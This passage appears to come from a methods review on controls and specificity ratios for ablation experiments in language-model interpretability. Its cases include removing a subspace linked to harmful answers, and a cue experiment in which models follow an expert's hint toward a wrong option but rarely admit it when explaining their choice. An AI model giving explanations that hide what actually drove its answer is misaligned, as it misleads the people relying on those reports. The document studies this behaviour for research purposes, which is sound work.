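Nadaf eliminated harmful answers by projecting a rank-4 subspace out of three layers during fine-tuning. As a control, Nadaf used the same code to remove a random rank-4 subspace from the same layers, which reduced harmful answers by 0.7% (95% interval −7.0% to +7.6%). An AI judge's average alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 59.4 points with the chosen subspace and by 0.9 with the random one. This is strong evidence against the idea that removing any four directions at these layers would have prevented the harmful answers.

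One limit Nadaf names is that this control did not match the chosen subspace in how much of the activation it carries. A random subspace of rank 4 holds about 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of the activation's squared length, and the chosen subspace holds much more. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of ablating this particular subspace from the effect of ablating any subspace the model uses heavily. Nadaf repeated the ablation after removing the subspace's overlap with the direction for the model's usual assistant character, and the result did not change. This rules out that direction as the explanation, but not other heavily used directions.

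Nadaf also drew only one random subspace. The control's three training seeds varied the fine-tuning but not the subspace. This limit seems less serious, because a second draw would have to behave very differently from the first to close the gap between 0.7% and 100%.

Matching the layer and the number of edits can overturn a conclusion, as it did for another of Henry's claims. Henry had argued that a concept's direction is best removed just after it settles. This happens at an average of 2.2 places in a network, and the method edits all of them. In the first version of the paper, the comparison edited only one layer, and editing the settled layers outperformed it by 32.5 percentage points. When Henry matched each of the method's edits with a comparison edit at a similar depth, editing the settled layers outperformed the comparison in only 263 of 493 cases, which is no better than chance.

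### Matching how much activation the subspace carries

Activations vary far more along some directions than others. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that after the third block of GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance in the residual stream. Directions that researchers derive from data tend to carry some of this extra variance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that separates true from false statements carried between 0.49% and 29.3% of the variance, depending on the task. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would carry about 0.02%.

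A direction can have a very large null ratio without carrying the concept being tested. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed the variation along the top principal component in eight models. GPT-2's loss per prediction rose by 0.80 nats, compared with 0.009 for a random direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the increases were 5.87 and 0.007 nats. These results give null ratios of about 90 and 800, although nobody had chosen the directions to represent any concept. In GPT-2, keeping only the coordinate's average value at each token position cut the increase to 0.004 nats, so most of the damage came from losing differences between positions.

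One way to match variance is to draw a random vector from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, then scale it to length one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes this comparison for experiments that push an activation in some direction and measure how much the output changes. It also points out that an earlier method, which pushed each activation towards another randomly generated one, removes part of the original activation because the direction of the push includes that activation's negative. *SteerCheck* matches variance more simply, using a random direction within the eight leading principal components.

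These methods match the general shape of the activations, but not the variance of the direction under test. In the earlier example with variances of 100, 4 and 1, a vector drawn from the matching distribution lies closer to the first axis than to the second 87% of the time. A researcher who tests the second axis will therefore usually compare it with a direction whose variance is much higher. Drawing many directions and keeping those whose variance is close to the target's would be more accurate.

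Sparse autoencoders make matching easier because researchers can count how often each feature is active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 features linked to self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B. This reduced the model's rate of explicit self-correction during activation steering from 3.8% to 2.8%. With three control sets of 26 random features, matched on how often and how strongly they were active, the rate rose slightly to 4.2%. This is evidence against the idea that ablating any equally active features would reduce self-correction, but the effect is only one percentage point and there were only three control sets.

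### Scrambled labels

Ablating a direction fitted to labelled data may have an effect because of the fitting procedure and the data, regardless of the labels. To test this, the researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the procedure and ablates the resulting direction. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) did this with texts scored for "energy". Removing the direction fitted to the real scores made a probe's predictions collapse, while removing one fitted to shuffled scores left them largely unchanged. Like other tests on probes, this one does not measure the model's own behaviour.

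Comparing with scrambled labels can also remove the dependence on width. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the squared length of the training loss's gradient lies in a probe's subspace. They divided this share by k/d and took the logarithm, then subtracted the same quantity for a control probe. The control's labels were random but consistent for each word, so that every "dog" might count as a verb. If the two probes have the same rank, k/d cancels and leaves

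log₂(share for the real probe / share for the control probe).

In the first 32 steps of training Pythia-1B, the real concepts had an advantage over the random labels in only 59% of measurements. From step 64 onward, they had an advantage in 90%.

However, scrambling doesn't always remove the concept. *SteerCheck* forms its scrambled direction by taking the differences between paired activations and randomly flipping their signs before averaging, and warns that the result can stay aligned with the real direction. Each difference combines the concept, which all pairs share, with a part that varies between pairs. Random flipping shrinks the average of each part at the same rate, and scaling the result to length one then restores their size. If the two parts are equally long, about a third of the scrambled direction's squared length lies along the real direction on average, however many pairs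 there are. This matters more for ablation than for steering. A scrambled direction is as likely to point towards the concept as away from it, so its steering effects tend to cancel over many draws, but projecting it out removes the same component whichever way it points.

### The cue experiment

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used both matched and scrambled comparisons to study how language models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question followed a sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option, X. This cue raised the rate at which three models chose X by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen X, the models mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the cue internally while explaining the answer.

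For each question, a second prompt had the expert endorse a different wrong option, X′. Eftekharizadeh used the differences between the paired activations to estimate an average effect for each option letter. The direction for a pair was the effect of X′ minus the effect of X, always estimated from other questions. The intervention used the layer where these effects best predicted new differences. At the last token of the question prompt, it either erased the activation's component along the direction or replaced it with its value from the X′ prompt (an interchange). The answer the model had to explain stayed fixed at X. The intervention's effect was the resulting shift in the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the shift from actually changing the cue.

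Eftekharizadeh compared each effect with that of a direction drawn to match the covariance of the activations, and with that of a direction fitted after shuffling the option labels. The measure is an inverted null ratio:

R = |effect of the comparison direction| / |effect of the cue direction|

An R of 0.5 corresponds to a null ratio of 2. For a result to pass, the 95% interval for the cue direction's effect must exclude zero, and the 95% interval for R must lie entirely below 0.5, so that the comparison reproduces less than half of the effect even at the interval's upper end. A third rule, the practical-zero gate, requires the whole interval for the comparison's effect to lie between −0.10 and +0.10. Eftekharizadeh added this rule because R becomes unstable when the cue direction's effect is close to zero. All the rules were set before the final test.

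| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of interchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | Detectable interchange effect, but fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Erasing has an effect, but fails against scrambled labels |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | Interchange passes |

The practical-zero gate did not affect these outcomes because all 48 comparisons passed it. Its limit of 0.10 is about 36 times the largest effect in the table.

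The most informative result came from Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the cue direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing the covariance-matched direction for all three random seeds. But erasing the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A researcher using only the covariance-matched comparison could have reported the effect as specific.

The stricter control varied by model, which is a good reason to run both the covariance-matched and scrambled-label controls. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the covariance-matched direction shifted the prediction towards X′ by 0.003 to 0.0055, while erasing the cue direction had no effect and erasing the scrambled-label direction shifted it slightly away from X′.

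The scrambled direction may also have contained information about the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, the option effects accounted for about 95% of the squared length of the differences between paired activations. Shuffling the labels changes how the procedure combines these differences, but the scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of them. With at most seven options, the option effects span at most six dimensions, and most of the scrambled direction should lie in that subspace. Erasing it would remove some information about the cue. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that the particular direction from X to X′ matters, but weaker evidence that the cue's identity doesn't matter. Eftekharizadeh likewise calls the comparison a stress test rather than a clean isolation of cue identity, because shuffling also changes which pairs of options appear together.

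### Auditing the size of the edits

Two directions of length one can produce edits of very different sizes. Erasing v changes the activation by |hᵀv|, its coordinate along v, and an interchange changes it by the difference between the two prompts' coordinates. Eftekharizadeh measured both kinds of edit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit from erasing the scrambled direction was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as that from erasing the cue direction, so edit size doesn't explain why the scrambled direction did so well. Erasing the covariance-matched direction produced an edit about 1.9 times as large as erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B, and more than three times as large in Qwen3-8B. We would expect this overshoot from drawing directions in proportion to the covariance.

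The audit also weakens the one result that passed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the interchange had an R of 0.16 to 0.23 against the scrambled direction and 0.01 to 0.04 against the covariance-matched one. But the scrambled edit was about 0.37 times as large as the cue direction's edit, and the covariance-matched edit about 0.08 times as large. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, R against a scrambled edit of equal size would be roughly 0.4 to 0.65, and the result would probably fail.

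But equalising the edits would have a drawback. In an interchange, the size of the edit is how far the coordinate moves when the cue changes, so a direction that doesn't carry the cue should have a small edit. Enlarging that edit would push the activation to values it doesn't take with either cue. The scrambled direction's relative edit of 0.37 is further evidence that the direction still carries part of the cue.

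The passing result has two other weaknesses. Changing the cue from X to X′ also makes the expert disagree with the answer the model has to explain, so the effect may reflect this disagreement rather than the option's identity. The effect is also only about 0.05% as large as that of actually changing the cue, which would be negligible for most purposes even if it were perfectly specific.

A researcher who copies whole components from one run to another has no fitted direction to scramble, but can change what the source run contains. Eftekharizadeh copied components from the run that answered the question into the run that explained the answer, which moved the prediction by 0.194. Copying from a run with the other cue, in which the expert endorsed a different option, moved it by 0.189. About 97% of the effect therefore did not depend on the cue, and Eftekharizadeh traced that portion to a mismatch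 in token positions. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the mismatch, the part that depended on the cue was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022.

### What passing and failing show

A high null ratio shows that the choice of subspace matters for the target behaviour, but not that other behaviours are safe. In the refusal categories studied by Sharma and colleagues, ablating the chosen subspaces caused broad damage, while random projections had only small effects on every category. The damage therefore came from what the chosen subspaces contained and not from projection itself.

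If an ablation fails a comparison, that intervention gave no evidence of specificity at the place and strength tested. The model might still use the concept through another subspace, at other token positions or in a nonlinear form, so Eftekharizadeh describes such a result as "not established". In the cue experiment, the rule for choosing a layer selected the second or third layer in every model, probably because the cue is easiest to read close to the words that state it. The explanation may depend on the cue somewhere else.

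The reason for a failure also matters. If the chosen subspace has no measurable effect, as in Qwen3-1.7B, a large R adds no information because there is no effect for a comparison to reproduce. If both subspaces have a clear effect, the researcher should check whether the comparison subspace still carries the concept, for example by measuring how far the coordinates in it move when only the concept changes. The damage is probably generic if they hardly move, but if they move a lot, the comparison has removed part of the concept too, and the null ratio understates how specific the chosen subspace is.

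## Units, floors, near-zero denominators and error bars

A subspace can beat random, matched and scrambled-label comparisons and still have a misleading ratio, because the ratio also depends on the unit of measurement and on how precisely the researcher knows the denominator.

### One ablation, five ratios

Suppose a model chooses between two verbs. It gives the correct verb a probability of 0.60 on every agreement prompt and 0.95 on every tense prompt. An ablation lowers these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.80.

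| Measure | Effect on agreement | Effect on tense | Off-target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percentage points) | 100 | 0 | infinite |
| Log-probability of the right verb (nats) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Probability of the right verb | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.48 |
| Logit difference | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.39 |

Accuracy changes only when the probability crosses 0.5. The logit difference is more sensitive to changes in probability near 0 and 1, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.80 counts for more than a fall from 0.60 to 0.45. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so if both tasks start from the same probabilities, a ratio of 5 in logit difference becomes about 25 in KL divergence.

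An off-target accuracy loss of zero is weak evidence that nothing changed. *ProvenAI* (2026), a paper on tracing answers to their source documents, proves that a change in a confident model's preferred word implies a minimum KL divergence, which is 0.32 nats if the model gave that word a probability of at least 0.9. But the KL divergence can also rise without changing the answer. If a model is choosing between two words, lowering the preferred word's probability from 0.80 to 0.60 produces a divergence of 0.09 nats, and the model still prefers the same word.

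The ratio can also depend on the metric in real models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that copied MLP activations between runs of GPT-2 XL to study how the model recalls facts. The relative effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 in probability but 1.22 in logit difference. With another way of corrupting the input, the two figures were 1.74 and 0.77, which are on opposite sides of 1.

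The choice of measure may matter less for finding the important parts of a network. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Weight Patching* (2026) found almost the same heads and neurons with KL divergence as with a measure of similarity between internal vectors. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends trusting the logit difference most when measures disagree, and using KL divergence to compare the model's full output. For a specificity ratio, it seems sensible to use the same measure in the numerator and denominator, and to report KL divergence on unrelated text separately to detect wider damage.

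Dividing by the size of the edit can also reverse a conclusion. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared rarely active features of a trained sparse autoencoder with similarly rare features of an untrained one. In raw KL divergence, ablating a trained feature typically had 0.68 times the effect of ablating an untrained one (95% interval 0.46 to 0.96). Per unit length of the edit, it had 1.69 times the effect (1.17 to 2.50). The raw figure better measures how much the model loses without the feature, and the adjusted figure better measures how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction. However, if KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's length, dividing by that length once corrects for only part of the difference in size.

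### Signed and absolute effects

As in the single-cell study, gains and losses cancel in a signed average but not in an absolute one. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-probability of the right verb by 0.40 nats on agreement prompts. On 100 tense prompts, it changes the log-probability by amounts scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10 nats. The average absolute change on tense is about 0.08 nats, which gives a ratio of 5. The signed average will usually be within 0.01 nats of zero, which gives a ratio of at least 40 in magnitude that may be positive or negative.

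The signed average measures whether the model became worse at tense overall. To claim that the ablation left tense alone, a researcher needs the absolute average, which measures whether the model's behaviour on tense changed. But if the researcher scores sampled answers, the absolute average also counts random variation between samples as damage, so it needs a baseline from two runs of the unablated model.

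Noël tested whether features whose directions act directly on the output have larger effects on the probability of the model's original top token. Of the measured changes in that probability, 46% were increases. The correlation was 0.02 with signed changes and 0.23 with absolute changes. The signed correlation alone would have hidden the relationship with effect size, because it only showed that the direction of the change was unrelated.

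### Floors and ceilings in an attention-head study

Huang (2026) found in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that GPT-2 small's accuracy was at its floor on one task and near its ceiling on another. The model has 12 attention sublayers, each with 12 heads that separately bring in information from earlier positions. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn by setting its output to zero.

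The target task was copying. The model read four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The control task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the sums. An ablation could therefore only have left accuracy on the sums unchanged or raised it. Any ablation that lowered copying accuracy and left the sums at 0% would have had an infinite specificity ratio, even if it had damaged the model's abilities in general.

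Accuracy was also a poor measure of harm to copying. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 0.44. An ablation that reduced the log-probability by 0.4 nats would lower the probability to about 0.29, and the right word could still be the most likely one. Huang therefore used log-probability for both tasks.

Half of the 200 copying prompts were used to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to test them. On the test prompts, ablating one of these heads raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). The average over 1,000 random sets of five heads was 0.029 nats, and no set matched the chosen heads. Random heads from the same layers averaged 0.051 nats, and no set came close to the chosen heads' average. Dividing the chosen heads' average by the random average gives a null ratio of about 14 for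 the fully random heads and 8 for the layer-matched ones. The middle 90% of the fully random sets ranged from −0.033 to 0.113 nats, so a single random set could have given almost any ratio above about 4, or a negative one.

The evidence for specificity to copying was much weaker. The chosen heads' effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, which implies an arithmetic effect of 0.273 nats and an off-target ratio of only 1.5. That difference was within the middle 90% of differences for random heads, which ran from −0.130 to 0.163 nats (p = 0.078). In the one larger run Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), with an off-target ratio of about 6.

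Log-probability only partly solves the floor problem. GPT-2's average log-probability for the correct sum was −7.44 nats, worse than the −3.66 it would have scored by guessing at random among the 39 possible sums. The model had no arithmetic ability to lose, so the 0.273 nats may reflect something else, such as a lower tendency to write numbers. A task that the model can do, but not perfectly, would have been a better control whatever the unit.

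Huang also found a programming error that no choice of unit would have revealed. GPT-2 joins the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. An existing program zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, when every entry could already contain contributions from all 12 heads. Across the 144 heads, the resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty program ran normally and produced plausible numbers. Huang's remedy is an automatic test to check that only the chosen head's slice changes before the mixing step.

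### When a ratio of zero means "not measured"

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) calculated off-target ratios in a small artificial network whose true features were known. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders, each with 128 directions, on the network's activations. The good autoencoder used up to 4 directions at a time, and the bad one used up to 13.

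For each of the 22 features, Bal chose the dictionary direction with the highest cosine to the true one, ignoring sign. With only that feature present in the input, Bal set the chosen direction's activity to zero and calculated

average fall in the feature's output / average absolute change in the other outputs.

The median ratio was 168.8 for the good autoencoder and 0 for the bad one. For 17 of the 22 features in the bad autoencoder, the chosen direction was never active when the feature was present, so the ablation removed nothing. The ratio was then 0/0, which is undefined, but Bal's program recorded it as zero. The same thing happened for two features in the good autoencoder. A reader who sees only the median of zero could wrongly conclude that the ablations missed their targets.

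This formula also has a signed numerator and an absolute denominator. If an ablation raises the target's output, the ratio is negative, and small side effects make it strongly negative. The lowest ratio in the audit, −902.5, came from an ablation that moved the target in the wrong direction and changed little else. Ranking features by this ratio would put a feature with a precise but reversed effect below one with no effect.

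Across both autoencoders, the cosine between the true and chosen directions correlated at 0.657 with the logarithm of the ratio. A closer geometric match tended to go with a more specific ablation, but the relationship was far from exact. The correlation also pools two very different dictionaries, and it depends on how the researcher handles zero and negative ratios, which have no logarithm.

Bal later retrained both autoencoders with stricter control over the computation and kept only matches with a cosine of at least 0.90. The median ratio became 133.8 (95% interval 107.0 to 167.4) for the good autoencoder and 68.3 (22.0 to 105.9) for the bad one. Among pairs where the direction was active, the correlations were 0.859 and 0.471, respectively. The bad autoencoder's median rose from 0 to 68.3 partly because poor matches were left out and partly because of the retraining, after which that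 autoencoder recovered 18 of the 22 features, compared with about a tenth before. The intervals account for variation between features but not between training runs, which seems to have been much larger.

Some of the remaining zero ratios came from dictionary directions that matched their feature almost perfectly except for the sign. The network had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, and the good autoencoder used a single dictionary direction for both. That direction was active only for feature 1, so ablating it gave a ratio of 535 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 8, even though its cosine with feature 8 was −0.9997. Setting its activation to a negative value raised feature 8's output, with a ratio of 310. Bal therefore reports how often the direction was active beside every ratio, to distinguish a weak effect from an ablation that changed nothing because the direction was already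 inactive.

Ratios in the hundreds may be possible only because the toy inputs contained one feature at a time. Bal ran a similar test with 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and law, on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts passed a looser cosine threshold of 0.5, and their median ratio was 1.63 (0.05 to 5.34). This interval includes 1, which would mean no specificity.

### Why small denominators make ratios explode

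With a target effect of 0.40 nats, an off-target effect of 0.02 gives a ratio of 20. At 0.01 the ratio is 40, at 0.001 it is 400, and at −0.01 it is −40. These off-target effects differ by at most 0.03 nats, which may be less than the measurement error.

A ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance (Franz, 2007, *Ratios*). Denominators near zero are common enough, and the resulting ratios large enough, that the average does not converge as the sample grows. It is therefore risky to calculate a ratio for each prompt or feature and then average them, because a few tiny denominators can dominate the result, as in the single-cell study, where the mean was almost four times the median. Franz found in simulations that the usual confidence interval for such an average can become less accurate as the sample grows, because it narrows around a biased value. Dividing the average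 target effect by the average off-target effect is usually safer, although the researcher still has to decide whether to average signed or absolute effects.

The median of individual ratios is also less sensitive to extreme values. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) reports medians for a score that divides one KL divergence by another, because some models had heavy-tailed ratios. But the median describes a typical item, so it can look excellent even when the ablation does serious damage on a minority of items.

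Adding a constant ε to the denominator keeps the ratio finite. In the example, 0.40/(0.02 + ε) is 13.3 with ε = 0.01 and 3.3 with ε = 0.10, so the constant can determine the answer. It also has the same units as the effect, and a value that is tiny in percentage points may be large in nats. *XAI-Refine* (2026), a paper on models that estimate the age of a brain, uses a bounded version:

target / (target + off-target + ε)

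With a negligible ε, this score is 0.95 for a ratio of 20 and 0.998 for a ratio of 400. It removes the explosion by giving all high ratios nearly equal scores, which is reasonable when the data can't distinguish them. The score works only if neither effect is negative, and *XAI-Refine* sets negative target effects to zero.

Taking the logarithm of the ratio treats 20 and 1/20 symmetrically and reduces the influence of extreme values on an average. But it doesn't help with zero or negative effects or make a poorly measured denominator more precise.

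The difference between the effects has none of these problems. If the target effect of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.05, and the off-target effect of 0.02 has an independent standard error of 0.02, the difference is 0.38, with a standard error of 0.054 and a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.49. *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of sycophancy in AI models, prefers differences for this reason. It estimated that a countermeasure had reduced one effect by 75%, with a 90% interval of about −90% to 256%.

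A difference can still be too noisy to be useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated SAEBench's targeted probe perturbation test five times on one autoencoder, changing only the random seed. When the test ablated 50 features, the average score was 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Chanin calculates that if two autoencoders are tested once each, their scores must differ by at least 0.083, almost as much as the average score, for the comparison to be reliable.

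### A confidence interval for the ratio

The standard method for a ratio of two averages is Fieller's, which tests each possible ratio ρ separately. If ρ is the true ratio, the target effect minus ρ times the off-target effect should be zero apart from measurement error. For independent effects T and O with standard errors s_T and s_O, the 95% interval contains every ρ for which

|T − ρO| / √(s_T² + ρ²s_O²) ≤ 1.96.

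This table applies the test to the example, in which T = 0.40, s_T = 0.05, O = 0.02 and s_O = 0.02.

| Possible ratio ρ | T − ρO | Standard error | Quotient (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −1.60 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | −19.60 | 20.00 | 0.98 |

The data rule out a ratio of 5 but not one of 1,000. As ρ grows, the quotient approaches O/s_O, which is 1, so it stays below 1.96 for large ρ. Squaring the inequality and solving the quadratic gives limits of −20.5 and 6.4, and the data exclude only the values between them. A ratio of −20.5 or below would mean that the ablation slightly improved the control task. If the researcher can rule that out, the ratio has a lower bound of about 6.4 and no upper bound.

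The result is still useful, because the target effect is probably at least six times the off-target effect. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer a ratio of 20 to one of 200. The interval has an upper bound only if the off-target effect is significantly different from zero. With 16 times as many prompts and the same estimates, both standard errors would be a quarter as large, and the interval would be 13.3 to 39.3.

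A common shortcut for the ratio's error bar combines the relative errors of the two effects, as one would for a product. Here it gives −19.5 to 59.5, which includes small positive ratios that the data rule out and omits large ones that fit the data. Franz recommends the shortcut only when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator.

Many interpretability papers use a bootstrap instead. The researcher draws prompts from the original set with replacement, recalculates the ratio, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The limits are always finite, even when the data support no upper bound. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) points out that such an interval can contain the true ratio far less than 95% of the time. Franz recommends bootstrapping the quotient in Fieller's test, including its standard error,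 and then solving for ρ. This method allows for effects that are not normally distributed and can still give an interval without an upper bound.

Discarding bootstrap samples with near-zero denominators makes the problem harder to see. For normalised scores, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps only bootstrap samples whose denominator is at least 0.01 in absolute value. In the Fieller example, this rule would discard about 24% of samples, including those with the most extreme ratios. Papers that use such a rule should report how many samples it removed.

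Like the practical-zero gate in the cue experiment, Nadaf's stricter condition uses an effect's whole interval. Nadaf reports the ratio, along with its interval and the denominator, only if the denominator's interval excludes zero. This prevents the worst errors, though Franz warns that reporting only the ratios with bounded intervals can lower their true coverage below 95%. Publishing both effects even when the ratio fails the condition avoids hiding those cases.

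The bootstrap also has to resample independent units. In one of Nadaf's experiments, 195 test items came from 75 prompts. Treating the items as independent would make the interval too narrow, so Nadaf resamples whole prompts with all their items. When the target and control come from the same prompts, the researcher should resample them together, because their errors may be correlated. If the claim covers retrained models or newly fitted subspaces, the interval also has to include the variation across training runs or fits.

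Bootstrap intervals also understate uncertainty when a score is at its floor. Huang's interval for arithmetic accuracy was 0.0% to 0.0%, because every sample drawn from 200 wrong answers contains only wrong answers. With 200 independent prompts, a true accuracy of up to about 1.5% would still produce no right answers at least 5% of the time. A measured off-target effect of exactly zero needs the same kind of upper bound before anyone calls the ratio infinite.

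### A minimum report

Researchers should report both effects in their original units, each with an interval, before giving a ratio. In the Fieller example, they could report that the ablation worsened performance by 0.40 nats on agreement (0.30 to 0.50) and 0.02 on tense (−0.02 to 0.06), and that the ratio is at least 6.4 if the effect on tense is not negative. Readers can calculate a ratio or a difference from these effects, but they can't recover the effects from a ratio of 20 alone.

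The report should also give the unablated model's performance on both tasks, the performance expected from guessing, and the effects of the comparison ablations. These baselines would have revealed the arithmetic floor in Huang's study. For sparse autoencoders, the report should state how often the feature was active and at which tokens the researcher measured the effect. Researchers often choose the token where a feature is most active, but Noël found that six autoencoders for the same model, trained from the same starting point, agreed on that token in only 13.9% of comparisons. Some of the apparent disagreement about a feature's importance came from measuring it at different tokens.

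The last item is a curve of both effects over the strength of the ablation or the rank of the subspace. Comparing two subspaces by their ratios at a single setting can reverse their ranking. Suppose that fully removing subspace A has an effect of 0.40 nats on the target and 0.02 on the control, while fully removing subspace B has effects of 0.80 and 0.10. The ratios are 20 and 8, so A looks better. But if removing half of B's component has an effect of 0.40 on the target and only 0.01 on the control, B does less collateral damage for the same target effect. The curve also shows where the target reaches its floor, after which a stronger ablation can only add damage elsewhere.

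## How the way of removing a concept changes the ratio

Two researchers can ablate the same subspace and get different ratios, because every ablation replaces what it removes with some value, and later layers use that value even if it is zero.

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The whole value, including its constant part | Later layers tuned to the constant part |
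| Orthogonal projection | Zeros, for the coordinates in a subspace | Everything along the subspace | Other features that share those directions |
| Mean ablation | The average over a set of inputs | Differences between inputs | The average may be a value that no input produces |
| Resample ablation | The value from a random input | This input's information | It inserts the other input's information |
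| Counterfactual replacement (an interchange intervention) | The value from a matched input with a different concept value | The concept's old value | Anything else that differs between the two inputs |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that costs the model least | Differences between inputs | As little as any constant can on the chosen task |
| LEACE | A shift that makes the concept's class averages equal | Everything a linear classifier could use | Features correlated with the concept |

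In a hypothetical example, a single direction has a coordinate of 6 in sentences with a plural subject, 4 in sentences with a singular subject, and 5 in arithmetic sums, where grammatical number doesn't arise. Each unit of change in the coordinate changes the target readout by 1 and the control readout by 0.2. This table gives the target effect on plural sentences and the off-target effect on sums.

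| Operation | New coordinate | Target effect | Off-target effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 1 on average | 0.2 | 5 |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |

If both effects came from the same plural sentences, all four ratios would be 5, because this example is linear. The ratios differ because sums start from a different coordinate. The infinite ratio is the least informative, since mean ablation leaves the activations for sums unchanged and so doesn't test whether sums depend on the direction.

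*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale. A dose of +1 is the original value, −1 is the value from a matched input of the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0. Zero ablation has a dose of −5 on plural sentences and +5 on singular ones, so it makes every sentence look extremely singular instead of removing number. A researcher would see plural verbs fail while singular verbs survived.

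### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does harm: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never arose in training. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by using the constant that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's. In practice, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

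No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. If the loss is the squared change in a linear readout, the mean is already the best constant. Replacing with the mean therefore differs from replacing with the best constant only because real networks and losses are more complicated.

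Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of that of resample ablation and 33% of that of mean ablation. On this task, most of the damage from the usual methods was spoofing. Spoofing can badly distort a ratio. If deletion does 0.80 nats of damage on the target and 0.10 on the control, and spoofing adds 0.80 to each, the ratio falls from 8 to 1.8.

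The best constant for optimal ablation depends on the task. If a researcher fits one constant for agreement and another for tense, the ratio will compare the effects of two different interventions. Using one constant for both, perhaps fitted on a mixture of agreement and tense prompts, avoids this.

The choice of replacement doesn't always matter much. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They replaced these neurons' values with those from an altered version of the problem. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains, a ratio of 10.3. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. The ratio ranged from 3.9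 for physical reasoning to 44.3 for language.

In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) similarly found that replacing zero ablation with mean ablation changed the size of its main contrast but not the sign. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) is less reassuring. Mean-ablating either of two sets of attention heads, one linked to reasoning training and one from the base model, lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The researchers then used zero ablation, partly because mean ablation hardly separated the sets. But zero ablation also removes each head's constant output, so a difference that appears only under zero ablation may have little to do with what the heads compute about a particular problem.

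### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the covariance of the activations to remove a concept with as little change as possible. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix. LEACE replaces the activation as follows:

h → h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

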